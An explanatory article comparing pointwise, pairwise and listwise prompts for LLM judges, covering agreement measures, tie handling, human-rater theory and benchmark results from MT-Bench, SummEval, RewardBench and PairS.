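# Pairwise, listwise and pointwise prompts for LLM judges, and how well each agrees with human raters

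## The three prompt formats and how agreement with people is measured

An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to evaluate output, usually text from another model, in place of a human rater. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents it as an attempt to combine two older methods, expert rating and automatic metrics. Expert raters read closely and consider context, but they are expensive, hard to scale and sometimes inconsistent. Automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which count the words a text shares with a reference text, are fast and consistent but miss most of what makes a story or a set of instructions good. Developers now use LLM judges to compare finished models and to supply the preferences that new models learn from. *FairJudge* (2026) describes both uses as central to the field.

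An LLM judge can replace human raters only if its verdicts resemble the ones people would have given. To check this, researchers give the judge outputs that people have already rated and compare the results. The human scores, choices or rankings are the human reference labels, and agreement is how closely the judge matches them. Agreement depends on the judge model, the task, the criteria in the prompt, and whether the judge sees one output at a time, two side by side, or a whole list.

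### What the judge sees and what it returns

Suppose a user asks for a two-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue, and three models reply. All three answers are correct, but A is clear, B is clumsy, and C runs to five sentences. A person ranks them A, B, C, from best to worst. The table shows a short prompt for each format, with invented outputs.

| Format | The prompt contains | Instruction | Output |
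|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | the question and one answer | "Rate this answer from 1 to 10." | A: 8, B: 8, C: 7 (three separate calls) |
| Pairwise | the question and two answers | "Which answer is better? Reply with its letter, or 'tie'." | A over B, A over C, B over C (three separate calls) |
| Listwise | the question and all three answers | "Rank these answers from best to worst." | A, C, B (one call) |

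Real prompts are longer, and the most widely copied ones come from Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. Their pointwise and pairwise prompts both list helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as criteria, and both require a short explanation before the verdict. The pairwise prompt also includes instructions to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the assistants' names, while the pointwise prompt has no warning about length. So an experiment that swaps one of these prompts for the other changes the instructions as well as the number of answers shown.

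Pairwise prompts also differ in how they treat ties. Gu and colleagues list versions with two options (one answer must win), three (a tie is allowed) and four (the judge says whether a tie is between two good answers or two bad ones).

Joint scoring is a hybrid format in which the judge sees two or more answers in one prompt but gives each its own score. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) calls the two-answer version "pairwise scoring", which readers may confuse with the ordinary pairwise format. The scores are not independent, because the judge can see the score it gave the first answer when it scores the next.

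The formats also differ in cost. For N answers to one question:

- Pointwise judging takes N calls.
- Pairwise judging takes N(N − 1)/2 calls to compare every pair once. It takes N(N − 1) to compare every pair in both orders, a common precaution against position bias, the tendency to favour an answer for where it stands in the prompt.
- Listwise judging takes one call.

Judging three answers takes 3 pointwise calls, 1 listwise call, or 3 pairwise calls (6 if each pair is judged in both orders). Six answers take 6 pointwise calls, 1 listwise call, or 15 pairwise calls (30 in both orders). A listwise prompt contains every answer, so one listwise call on N answers involves about as much reading as N pointwise calls. In a full set of pairwise comparisons, the judge reads each answer N − 1 times, or twice that in both orders. Adding a seventh answer takes one more pointwise call, but six or twelve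 more pairwise calls.

### Turning one kind of output into another

A study that compares prompt formats has to convert scores, choices and rankings into a common form, usually preferences between pairs.

Two scores are turned into a preference by picking the answer with the higher score. *JudgeBench* (2024) does this with reward models, which are trained to output a number for how good an answer is. The size of the gap is lost, so 8 against 7 counts the same as 10 against 1. Equal scores count as a tie, which happens often. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, score answers from 1 to 9 without writing an explanation first, and took the most probable score each time. The scores tied on 17% of the pairs in one benchmark and 21% in another. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, they tied on 35% and 45%. In some of these ties, the judge's probabilities still favour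 one answer. A study can recover that preference by using the mean of the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one.

The easiest way to turn preferences into a ranking is to count wins. In the example, A has two wins, B has one and C has none, so the ranking is A, B, C. This ranking, too, loses the size of each difference. Counting wins also fails if the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because each answer then has one win and no ranking fits all three verdicts. There are methods for combining such results, but they rely on assumptions of their own.

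A ranked list of N answers converts into N(N − 1)/2 pairwise preferences, which never contradict each other because each answer beats every answer below it. But the list can't record that two answers are equally good. The listwise prompt of Wang and colleagues told the judge to break ties at random, and in the data these random orderings look the same as real preferences.

Preferences and ranks can't be converted back into absolute quality scores. A judge may prefer A to B when both answers are excellent or when both are useless. Checking whether an answer meets a quality standard therefore requires a score, or at least the four-option version of the pairwise prompt.

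### Measures of agreement

Once everything is in pairs, the obvious measure is exact agreement:

exact agreement = pairs where judge and person give the same verdict ÷ all pairs

A tie is a verdict like any other here, so a judge that declares a tie where the person chose a winner is wrong. The main alternative gives such a judge half a point:

accuracy with half credit = (correct winners + ½ × ties) ÷ all pairs

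This version suits datasets in which the human raters always pick a winner. Answering "tie" gets half a point, the same as a random guess gets on average, so a judge that always answers "tie" scores 50%. Some studies use neither version and drop every pair that the judge or the human raters called a tie.

In the example, the person's ranking implies three preferences: A over B, A over C and B over C. The pointwise scores of 8, 8 and 7 match two of these and tie on A and B. Exact agreement is therefore 2/3, or 67%, and agreement rises to 2.5/3, or 83%, if the tie gets half credit.

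| | Pairwise | Pointwise | Listwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct / tied / wrong | 3 / 0 / 0 | 2 / 1 / 0 | 2 / 0 / 1 |
| Exact agreement | 100% | 67% | 67% |
| Accuracy with half credit | 100% | 83% | 67% |
| Agreement with ties dropped | 100% | 100% | 67% |

The pairwise judge leads the pointwise judge by 33 points, 17 points or nothing, depending on the tie rule, even though each judge's outputs are the same in all three rows. Three pairs are far too few to conclude anything about formats, but the same arithmetic applies to a thousand pairs, so any reported gap between pointwise and pairwise judging should be accompanied by its tie rule.

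Raw percentages have another weakness. If people prefer the newer of two models in 80% of pairs, a judge that always picks the newer model agrees with them 80% of the time without reading anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P − E) ÷ (1 − E)

P is the observed exact agreement. E is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. The judge that always picks the newer model has P = 0.8 and E = 0.8, so its kappa is 0.

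For scores and rankings the usual measure is Spearman's rank correlation. With n answers and no ties it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between an answer's rank from the person and its rank from the judge. The listwise judge's A, C, B against the person's A, B, C has differences of 0, 1 and 1, which gives ρ = 0.5. Where ranks tie, the answers share the average rank and ρ is the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For the pointwise judge's 8, 8 and 7 that comes to 0.87.

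The value of ρ depends heavily on which answers go into the calculation. A researcher can compute ρ among the answers to each prompt and average over prompts, or pool every answer in the dataset and compute it once. Suppose a person gives the answers to an easy question 9, 8 and 7 and the answers to a hard question 4, 3 and 2, while the judge gives 8, 8, 8 and 3, 3, 3. The pooled correlation is 0.88, even though the judge doesn't distinguish between the answers to either question. A judge can get a high pooled correlation just by identifying which questions were answered badly, which is useful for monitoring a system but doesn't help in choosing between two replies to the same question. Only judges that give scores can be measured this way directly, since pairwise and listwise verdicts don't compare answers to different questions.

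### The 2023 MT-Bench study and the human ceiling

Most of this practice goes back to the study by Zheng and colleagues, which gave the field the name "LLM-as-a-judge". They wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions in eight categories, including writing and maths, each with a follow-up question. Six models answered, from the weak LLaMA-13B to GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest. The researchers recruited 58 people, mostly graduate students, who compared two anonymous answers at a time and chose the better one or a tie, producing about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 then judged the same material both pairwise, with each pair shown in both orders, and pointwise, on a scale of 1 to 10. If its pairwise verdict changed with the order, the researchers counted a tie.

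The paper defines agreement between two kinds of judge as the chance that two randomly chosen judges, one of each kind, give the same verdict on a random question. The results below are for the first turn of the conversations.

| | Ties included | Ties dropped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 pairwise with a person | 66% | 85% |
| GPT-4 pointwise with a person | 60% | 85% |
| One person with another | 63% | 81% |
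| Majority of people with one person | 81% | 90% |

The famous claim that GPT-4 agrees with people more than 80% of the time, as often as people agree with each other, comes from the right-hand column, which excludes ties. Dropping ties removed 36% of the pairwise comparisons and 42% of the pointwise ones, presumably the harder ones. It also raised the agreement expected from random guessing from 33% to 50%. Using those guessing rates as E in the kappa formula gives the pairwise judge about 0.49 with ties and 0.70 without, so the higher guessing rate explains only part of the rise in agreement. Agreement also depends on which models are compared. It ranged from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs, and a set that includes both LLaMA-13B and GPT-4 has many lopsided pairs.

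The study found that pairwise judging agreed with people more often than pointwise judging did, by six points, when ties were included, but had no lead when they were excluded. On the second turn, the lead was seven points with ties and one without. Results were similar on 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, where members of the public put their own questions to two anonymous models and vote. The lead there was four points with ties and two without. Much of the difference therefore came from pointwise scores that tied where people had a preference. Zheng and colleagues concluded that pointwise judging was sometimes slightly worse but easier to scale, and used it for MT-Bench's model scores.

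GPT-4 agreed with people more often than people agreed with each other (85% against 81%). Zheng and colleagues explain this with an example in which three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three possible pairs of voters agrees, so human agreement is 1/3. A judge whose verdict is A matches two of the three voters and scores 2/3. A judge can therefore exceed human agreement by siding with the majority, because individual votes are noisier than the majority verdict. The last row of the table gives the agreement between the majority verdict and a single voter, which is the highest score any fixed set of verdicts can reach on those votes. That maximum is 90%, so GPT-4's 85% is good but could be higher. With ties included, the gap is much larger, with GPT-4 at 66% and the maximum at 81%.

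People were also not always firm in their votes. When a person disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed them its explanation. People called the explanation reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%.

Later papers often use MT-Bench differently, and their numbers do not match the 2023 ones. Wang and colleagues compute accuracy only on cases where every voter chose the same winner, which leaves 1,132 of 1,814. This removes most of the noise in the human votes, along with many of the close calls. Only 961 of the 1,814 cases have more than one vote, so at least 171 of the "unanimous" cases must rest on one person's opinion.

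### RewardBench, SummEval and the question people were asked

Another way to avoid human disagreement is to use pairs whose right answer few people would dispute. Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, note that disagreement among raters limits accuracy on older preference datasets to between 60% and 70%. They built RewardBench to test reward models, and other researchers have since used it to test prompted judges. It has 2,985 items, each with a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one, and a person has verified every choice. Often the rejected answer has a known defect. Nearly half of the items (1,431) are reasoning problems, which pair correct code with buggy code or a reference mathematics solution with a model's wrong one. The rest cover ordinary chat (358), chat with trick cases (456) and safety (740). A model earns a point when it gives the chosen answer the higher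 score, so guessing earns 50% on average.

High accuracy on RewardBench therefore shows that a judge can find defects that people have confirmed, but it is weaker evidence that the judge shares people's tastes when responses have no obvious defects. The benchmark has also become easier as models have improved. Its successor, *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), uses new prompts written by people, and models score about 20 points lower on it.

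*SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020), by contrast, uses scores as labels. It covers 100 news articles, each summarized by 16 models. Three experts and five crowd workers rated every summary from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency with the article, fluency and relevance. The experts agreed poorly at first, with a Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that handles several raters and numerical scores) of 0.41. Alpha rose to 0.71 after a second round in which they revisited their largest disagreements and could see one another's scores. The crowd workers reached 0.49 among themselves, but their average scores had almost no correlation with the experts'. On this dataset, "agreement with people" therefore means agreement with three experts whose final scores were not independent.

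The human raters' task also differed between datasets, which may bias a comparison of formats. MT-Bench's voters compared two answers under nearly the same instructions as GPT-4's pairwise prompt, plus a request to use the tie button sparingly. A pointwise judge instead scores each answer alone, on a scale coarse enough to produce many ties, and these ties lower its measured agreement because the voters were told to avoid them. Some of the pairwise lead on such data could therefore come from the match between the judge's task and the voters' task. SummEval should favour judges that give scores, though its raters saw the summaries in groups of five, so their task was closer to joint scoring than to pointwise rating. To separate the effect of the format from the effect of the match, people would have to both compare and score the same outputs, and none of these three datasets has both kinds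 of label.

Studies still routinely ask LLM judges and people for different kinds of verdict. *MindTailor* (Han, Cho and Bak, 2026) tested a system that writes emotional support for people who post about their troubles online. Three LLM judges compared its replies with rival replies in pairs, three times in each order, and almost never declared a tie. Five psychology-trained experts and 50 users instead scored replies out of five on several qualities and gave an overall ranking. Both methods favoured the new system. To check whether judges and people agreed on individual replies, one would first have to convert one kind of verdict into the other and decide how to treat ties, which would be common only in the people's scores.

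## Theory and studies of human raters: why comparing may be easier than scoring

Researchers compared people's scores for items with their choices between items long before LLM judges existed. Their work gives several reasons to expect comparing to be more accurate than scoring, but some depend on human traits that LLM judges lack.

### Thurstone's model

The psychologist L. L. Thurstone published the standard model of comparison in 1927. Every item has a true quality, but a person perceives that quality plus some random noise. Faced with two items, the person picks whichever seems better at that moment. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015), in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, give its most widely used version. If A is truly better than B by a gap g, and the noise in the comparison is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, then

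P(the person chooses A) = Φ(g ÷ σ)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With no gap the choice is a coin toss, and with a large gap it is nearly certain. (Swapping the normal curve for a logistic one gives the Bradley-Terry model, a common way to turn many comparisons into a ranking.)

Now suppose the person scores each item separately, and each score has noise with standard deviation s. Subtracting one score from the other adds their variances, so the noise in the difference has standard deviation √(s² + s²), or about 1.41s. The scores therefore put the pair in the right order with probability Φ(g ÷ 1.41s).

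If two responses differ in true quality by 0.5 and each score has noise with a standard deviation of 1, separate scores order them correctly Φ(0.35) = 64% of the time. A direct comparison is correct Φ(0.71) = 76% of the time if its noise is 0.7, and 69% if its noise is 1. The two methods are equally accurate when the comparison noise is 1.41. At 2, the comparison is correct only 60% of the time, so separate scoring is more accurate.

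The model alone doesn't imply that comparing is more accurate than scoring. If a person perceives each item with the same independent noise in both tasks, and the score noise is 1, then the comparison noise is √2, or about 1.41, and the two formats are equally accurate. Comparing is more accurate only if the errors on the two items partly cancel or scoring adds errors of its own. The errors partly cancel when they are positively correlated. With a correlation of r, the comparison noise is √(2(1 − r)), so reducing it to 0.7 requires a correlation of about 0.75. Scoring adds errors when people have to decide what a 7 means, or when the scale has too few steps.

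How much a coarse scale lowers agreement with human raters depends on how a study treats ties. If the scores in the example are rounded to whole numbers, so that one step on the scale is as large as the noise, they order 50% of pairs correctly and 24% wrongly, and tie on 26%, averaged over where the items fall on the scale. Counting each tie as half correct gives 63% agreement, one point below the unrounded scores. But if the human rater always picks a winner and ties count as disagreements, agreement drops to 50%. Rounding alone can therefore give pairwise comparison a lead that depends on the tie rule, like the one Zheng and colleagues found with GPT-4.

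### Experiments on comparing and scoring

Anyone can turn two scores into a comparison by checking which is higher. This guarantees that scores contain at least as much information as comparisons only if people make the same errors in both tasks. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) makes this point and tests whether the errors are the same.

They ran seven tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small online jobs for pay. Each task had 100 workers, assigned at random to score items or to compare them in pairs. The researchers converted the scores to comparisons between consecutive items and counted a tie as half an error. The final version of the work, Shah and colleagues' *Topology-dependent Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016), reports these error rates:

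| Task | Comparing | Scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Area of a circle | 6% | 17% |
| Age of a person in a photograph | 13% | 17% |
| Distance between two cities | 17% | 20% |
| Number of spelling mistakes | 40% | 42% |
| Pitch of a piano note | 20% | 29% |
| Quality of an advertising tagline | 44% | 42% |
| Relevance of a search result | 31% | 35% |

Comparing had a lower error than scoring in six of the seven tasks. The last two tasks have no correct answers, so their error is how often workers disagreed with each other. These two tasks are the most like judging text for quality. Disagreement was two points lower with scoring in one and four points lower with comparing in the other.

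Only the circles and piano notes have gaps of more than four points. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalyses six of the seven tasks and lists between 184 and 630 answers per format for each. With a few hundred answers per format, chance can easily produce a gap of three or four points. There is good evidence that comparing helps with some perceptual tasks, but much weaker evidence that it helps with matters of taste.

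The error rates also give a rough estimate of the noise. If every pair within a task were equally hard, comparison noise would be about 0.9 times the score noise for circles and piano notes, and between 1.1 and 1.25 times for ages, distances and spelling. These ratios are all below the break-even value of 1.41 but above the 0.7 in the example. The estimate is rough because real pairs vary in difficulty.

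Workers who compared also finished sooner, in 44% to 73% of the time that scoring took. But a single comparison took roughly as long as a single score. The workers who compared gave about half as many answers, because their version put the same questions in pairs.

Even if comparisons have a lower error rate per answer, scores may give better estimates of how good each item is, because a score can take many values and a comparison has only two possible answers. Shah and colleagues proved that, in their models, the estimation error shrinks at the same rate in both formats as answers accumulate, so the choice depends on how noisy each format is, not on the number of items or the budget. They advise first collecting a few answers of each kind on items with known values to measure the noise.

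They tried this with groups of five workers. For piano notes, where comparing was clearly better per answer, estimates from comparisons had a squared error of 0.44, against 0.51 from scores. For spelling, where the two formats were close, scores were very slightly better (0.350 against 0.358). Comparisons gave a better ordering in both tasks. They also report a large advantage for comparisons on city distances, but that result is doubtful because the 2015 version repeats the old group estimate unchanged, even though the scoring error was lowered from 46% in the 2014 paper to 20% in later versions.

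### Political texts and school essays

Researchers who measure opinions in text have used comparison for similar reasons. In *A Pairwise Comparison Framework for Fast, Flexible, and Reliable Human Coding*, Carlson and Montgomery (2017) had online workers compare political texts, and tested the method on advertisements for US Senate candidates and on State Department human rights reports. For the advertisements, workers read two transcripts and chose the one that was more negative about the candidates it mentioned. A statistical model then used these choices to give each advertisement a negativity score. The data include 935 advertisements and 9,489 comparisons, according to *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025).

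Licht and colleagues cite the study as evidence that comparisons by trained online workers measure such qualities more reliably than direct ratings by experts. According to the documentation for the text-scaling software textscale, the older expert code for the same advertisements has just five steps, from "promoting" to "attacking". Each advertisement appeared in about 20 comparisons. A score that pools 20 judgements on a continuous scale should be steadier than a five-step code even if comparing is no easier than rating, so the result is only weak evidence about the format itself. Narimanzadeh, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2023), in *Crowdsourcing Subjective Annotations Using Pairwise Comparisons Reduces Bias and Error*, also favour comparison, but they compare it with a majority vote on labels, not with averaged scores.

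Schools use a version of this method called comparative judgement. *Pair2Score* (Hallaç and Oğul, 2026) describes how several assessors repeatedly choose the better of two essays, judging each as a whole, and a model such as Bradley-Terry turns the choices into quality scores. Assessors don't have to agree on what separates one grade from the next. However, the method pools many judgements per essay, so a fair test against scoring would average the same number of scores per essay.

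Hallaç and Oğul's own experiment helps to separate the effect of training on pairs from the effect of having people make comparisons. They took 3,911 essays that people had already scored for grammar, vocabulary and syntax, and used the scores to create ordered pairs. They then trained a small Llama model to order the pairs before training it to predict the scores. They tested eight variants of this extra stage on each of the three traits, and average agreement with the human scores was higher than with ordinary training in only 4 of the 24 cases. The largest gains were under 0.01 on a kappa scale. No person had compared these essays, so the pairs contained no new judgements. We would expect such a small effect if comparison helps because people make fewer errors when they compare, rather than because models learn better from pairs.

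### Do ratings contradict comparisons?

Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, report that ratings and comparisons of the same answers disagree about 60% of the time, both for people and for an LLM judge. Different people did the two tasks, so the study doesn't show that individuals contradict themselves when they switch from rating to comparing.

The researchers took 500 pairs of answers written by Alpaca-7B, an early open model. Thirteen Mechanical Turk workers rated single answers from 1 to 7, and another 13 compared pairs, with "equal" as an option. Four workers judged each item, and the analysis combined the verdicts of three of them. The combined results were:

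| | People | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Same verdict | 40.6% | 42.0% |
| Tie in one format only | 45.0% | 49.1% |
| Opposite winners | 14.2% | 8.9% |

Most of the disagreement involves a tie in one format and a winner in the other, and opposite winners are much less common. Agreement between the formats is still poor. Given how often each group used each verdict, chance would produce 33% agreement among the human raters, so kappa is only 0.11.

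Isolating the effect of format requires knowing how much two groups would disagree if both had done the same task. The paper's closest figure compares one worker's comparison with the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side says "equal". Agreement is 62.7%. The same rule gives 40.6 + 22.5 = 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons, so ordinary disagreement between people could account for most of the 60% disagreement between the two formats. Format may still have some real effect, because combined verdicts should be less noisy than a single worker's.

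GPT-3.5-Turbo is a better test of self-contradiction, because the same model gave both ratings and comparisons for 42,000 pairs. But the two prompts differed in more than format. The researchers told the model to think step by step when rating, but to give only its choice when comparing. They also recorded a tie when swapping the order of a pair changed the model's choice, so some of the ties in the comparisons reflect position bias.

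Bansal and colleagues suggest that people attend to different things when comparing answers than when rating them. In one example, workers who compared answers liked one for its density, while those who rated answers marked it down for that. The abstract, however, describes a case in which raters favoured the denser answer. Such cases can explain particular disagreements but don't establish a general rule.

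A second experiment in the paper is stronger evidence that format matters. The researchers trained one reward model on GPT-3.5-Turbo's ratings and another on its comparisons, and used each to pick the best of 64 Alpaca answers. People then judged the picks against answers from an older OpenAI model. When people compared answers, the comparison-trained model's picks won 45% of the time, the rating-trained model's picks 39%, and randomly chosen answers 34%. When people rated answers instead, the two models' gains over random choice were nearly equal, at 4.3 and 5 points.

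### Which reasons carry over to an LLM judge

One common argument for comparison is that people differ in severity. A strict rater may give a good answer 6 while a lenient one gives a poor answer 7. Singh, Purwar and Srivastava (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge for Voice-Agent Evaluation*, had three trained annotators score customer-service conversations with the same rubric. On one set of 40 telecom conversations, their average scores for getting key details right were 0.84, 0.72 and 0.81, and their average counts of the turns the agent needed to recover from an error were 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0.

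In the earlier example, accuracy falls if different people score the two items and their severity differs. If severity varies between people with a standard deviation of 1, the noise in the difference rises from 1.41 to 2 and accuracy falls from 64% to 60%. If one person scores both items, their severity cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. A person who compares the items also applies the same severity to both. People may also become stricter or more tired during the day, and comparison protects against this because they judge both items at the same moment.

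Neither problem affects a single LLM judge in the same way. A fixed model with a fixed prompt, called afresh for every answer, has no memory of earlier answers and does not tire. It may be harsh or lenient, but if it shifts every score by the same amount, the ranking stays the same, as with scores of 8, 8 and 7 and scores of 6, 6 and 5. Singh and colleagues found large offsets in GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. On the telecom conversations, both models gave about twice the human score for user experience, but a quarter or less of the human score for the safety of irreversible actions. Such offsets don't change one judge's ranking on one criterion, but they matter if a score has to clear a fixed threshold or if different models score different answers.

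This removes one of the best reasons for asking human raters to compare rather than score, but not all of them. In the experiments by Shah and colleagues, each converted comparison used two scores from the same worker, so any constant severity had already cancelled out. Comparing still did better on circles and piano notes. That advantage must come from drift, the difficulty of using a number scale, or errors specific to each item. An LLM judge doesn't drift, but it may still have the other two problems.

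Licht and colleagues found that LLM scores cluster heavily on a few numbers. Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the political advertisements either a 1 or an 8 when asked to rate their negativity from 1 to 9. A longer scale isn't a simple fix, because models favour multiples of 5 and 10 on scales from 0 to 100. A coarse scale can also make a judge's severity matter again, even when that severity is constant. For example, a lenient judge that gives every decent answer an 8 can't show which of them is better.

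Item-specific noise is harder to average out with an LLM judge than with human raters. A person who rereads an essay may notice something new, and averaging several people's scores removes some of their errors. An LLM run at low temperature gives much the same score each time, so if it misreads an answer, repeating the call probably won't correct the error. Across many answers, these fixed errors still behave like noise in Thurstone's model. Comparison would help only if putting two answers in one prompt changed the errors or made them cancel.

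### Competing explanations and how to test them

Some explanations for any advantage of pairwise judging therefore apply to both people and models, while others apply mainly to models. More than one can be true at once, but each implies a prediction that could prove false.

| Explanation | Proposed cause | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse scales | Separate scores tie or bunch together and hide the judge's preference | The lead is just as large with finer scores |
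| Shared context | Seeing both answers lets the judge apply one standard and notice differences | Joint scoring orders pairs no better than separate scoring |
| Preference training | Developers train models on pairs of answers, so choosing is more familiar than scoring | The same model shows an equal lead before preference training |
| Matching labels | The people who supplied the labels also compared | The lead is just as large when people scored the answers |
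| Overload from long lists | Too many answers in one prompt make each judgement worse | Accuracy on the same pairs stays level as the list grows |

The coarse-scale explanation is the easiest to test, because a researcher can keep the same prompt and replace the most likely score with the probability-weighted mean. If comparison's lead over scoring then disappears, coarse scores caused it.

The effect of seeing both answers together is harder to isolate. Some of a judge's errors concern the question rather than the answer, and these affect both scores in the same way even when the answers are scored separately. Seeing the answers together can therefore help only with errors that differ between the two calls. A related argument for the ranking method PairS is that a model's scoring standards differ from people's even where its comparisons agree with theirs. Joint scoring, which shows both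 answers but gives each its own score, can separate the effect of context from the effect of choosing. When Bansal and colleagues asked for ratings of two answers side by side, the resulting preferences disagreed with those from separate ratings on 58% of 500 pairs. This fits the idea that context changes scores, but without knowing how often two rounds of separate ratings would disagree, we can't conclude that the joint ratings were better.

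Shared context could also make judgements worse. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Pairwise or Pointwise?* that comparison amplifies small differences in tone or style unrelated to the stated criterion. In Thurstone's terms, the two errors then no longer cancel, and the comparison noise may rise above the break-even point. A judge could become more decisive but less accurate, and studies that measure only how often it picks a winner would not detect the loss of accuracy.

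If pairwise prompts do better only with chat models, preference training would explain it, since developers commonly train these models on human choices between answers. A clean test would compare the same model before and after that training. Comparing two unrelated models wouldn't be enough, because they differ in size and in many other ways.

The last explanation is that listwise prompts overload the judge with too many options. Shah and colleagues cite advice from psychology to ask people about no more than seven options at a time, because human memory is limited, and they expect each choice to become noisier as options are added. A model has the whole list in its prompt, so this memory limit may not apply to it. If models are overloaded too, a judge that orders two answers correctly when it sees only those two should more often get their order wrong when they appear with a dozen others.

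## Benchmark studies comparing pointwise and pairwise judging

### Small open models in 2023

In the MT-Bench study, GPT-4 agreed with human raters more often when it compared two answers than when it scored each one separately, but ties accounted for most of the difference. *LLM Comparative Assessment* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023) found a far larger gap with smaller judges. It tested four sizes of Google's FlanT5 and two of Meta's Llama-2-chat, all open models, ranging from 220 million to 13 billion parameters. It used four datasets of texts that people had already scored: SummEval, podcast summaries, replies in conversations, and sentences that models wrote from database entries.

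With the pointwise prompt, the LLM judge scored each text from 1 to 10 on one quality, such as coherence. With the pairwise prompt, it chose which of two texts was better on that quality. The researchers ran every pair in both orders and ranked the texts by the share of comparisons each won. The table gives Spearman correlations with the human scores on SummEval. It also covers G-Eval, a scoring method that uses detailed instructions for each quality and takes the probability-weighted mean of the possible scores.

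| Judge | Format | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlanT5-3B | Plain scoring | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| | G-Eval scoring | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| | Pairwise | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Llama-2-13B | Plain scoring | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| | G-Eval scoring | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.38 |
| | Pairwise | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| ChatGPT | Scoring | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.44 |

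FlanT5-3B's scores barely agreed with human ratings, but its pairwise comparisons of summaries agreed with them better than ChatGPT's scores did on three of the four qualities. The ChatGPT figures come from another study, which used more detailed prompts. The human raters scored the summaries rather than comparing them, so the pairwise advantage can't come from the judge and the raters doing the same task.

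However, plain scoring was a weak baseline. The prompt was one or two lines long, and the researchers sampled each score at temperature 1, which adds randomness. For comparisons, they avoided this randomness by taking the answer the model gave the higher probability. G-Eval removes the sampling noise from scoring and improves the instructions. With Llama-2-13B, these changes raised the correlation for coherence from 0.10 to 0.53, above the pairwise result. With Llama-2-7B, G-Eval beat comparison on three of the four qualities, but with the three larger FlanT5 models, comparison stayed ahead on all four. Some of the reported advantage of comparison therefore comes from testing it against a poor scoring method, and how much depends on the judge.

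The podcast results suggest that Llama-2-7B's scores were very noisy but still informative. For individual summaries, its scores had a correlation of only 0.03 with people's scores, while its comparisons had a correlation of 0.37. But when Liusie and colleagues ranked whole summarization systems, which averages over many podcasts, the two formats did about equally well (0.885 for scores and 0.882 for comparisons), so someone who only wanted to know which system was best could have used either.

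Pairwise comparison also failed in some cases. When FlanT5-3B judged whether a sentence kept the meaning of the database entries, its correlation with human ratings was 0.39 with scoring and 0.13 with comparison. When comparing, it chose the first sentence 85% to 89% of the time, so its choices had little to do with what the sentences said. Liusie and colleagues think models of this size can't read the database format. The larger FlanT5-11B and Llama-2-13B both exceeded 0.5 with comparison.

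### PairS and the GPT-4 generation

*Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4-turbo. It also introduced PairS, a method that ranks texts from pairwise verdicts without comparing every pair. Like the merge sort algorithm, PairS sorts small groups of texts, then merges two sorted groups by repeatedly asking the judge which of the two top texts is better. The simple version accepts each answer. A more careful version keeps both possible orders when the judge's probabilities are close to even, then picks the ranking whose neighbouring pairs the judge's probabilities favour most.

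In the pointwise baseline, the LLM judge rated each text with a whole number from 1 to 5. The table shows Spearman correlations with human scores for this baseline and for PairS, on news summaries (News Room and SummEval) and short stories (HANNA).

| Judge | News Room coherence | SummEval coherence | SummEval consistency | HANNA coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 0.55 → 0.64 | 0.44 → 0.53 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.35 → 0.44 |
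| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.32 → 0.42 | 0.49 → 0.45 | 0.22 → 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.32 → 0.55 | 0.23 → 0.28 | 0.37 → 0.30 | 0.30 → 0.29 |
| Llama-2-chat 7B | 0.02 → 0.43 | 0.12 → 0.17 | 0.18 → 0.31 | 0.25 → 0.29 |

GPT-4-turbo agreed with human raters at least as well with PairS as with direct scoring on all eleven combinations of dataset and quality in the study. This is better evidence for pairwise comparison than the 2023 results, because GPT-4-turbo was already a competent scorer. Ties don't seem to explain much of the gain either, since G-Eval, whose weighted means rarely tie, raised GPT-4-turbo's agreement with human raters on SummEval coherence only from 0.44 to 0.45.

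Consistency with the source article is the main exception among the news summaries. On this criterion, GPT-3.5-turbo and Mistral 7B agreed less with human raters when they compared summaries than when they scored them one at a time, and GPT-4-turbo's agreement barely changed. Liu and colleagues note that human raters gave 86.7% of SummEval's summaries the top score of 5 for consistency. If those scores were distributed at random, both summaries would have a 5 in about 75% of pairs, so the human scores would favor neither. The pairwise prompt still makes the judge pick one, while a pointwise judge can match the human scores by giving both a 5.

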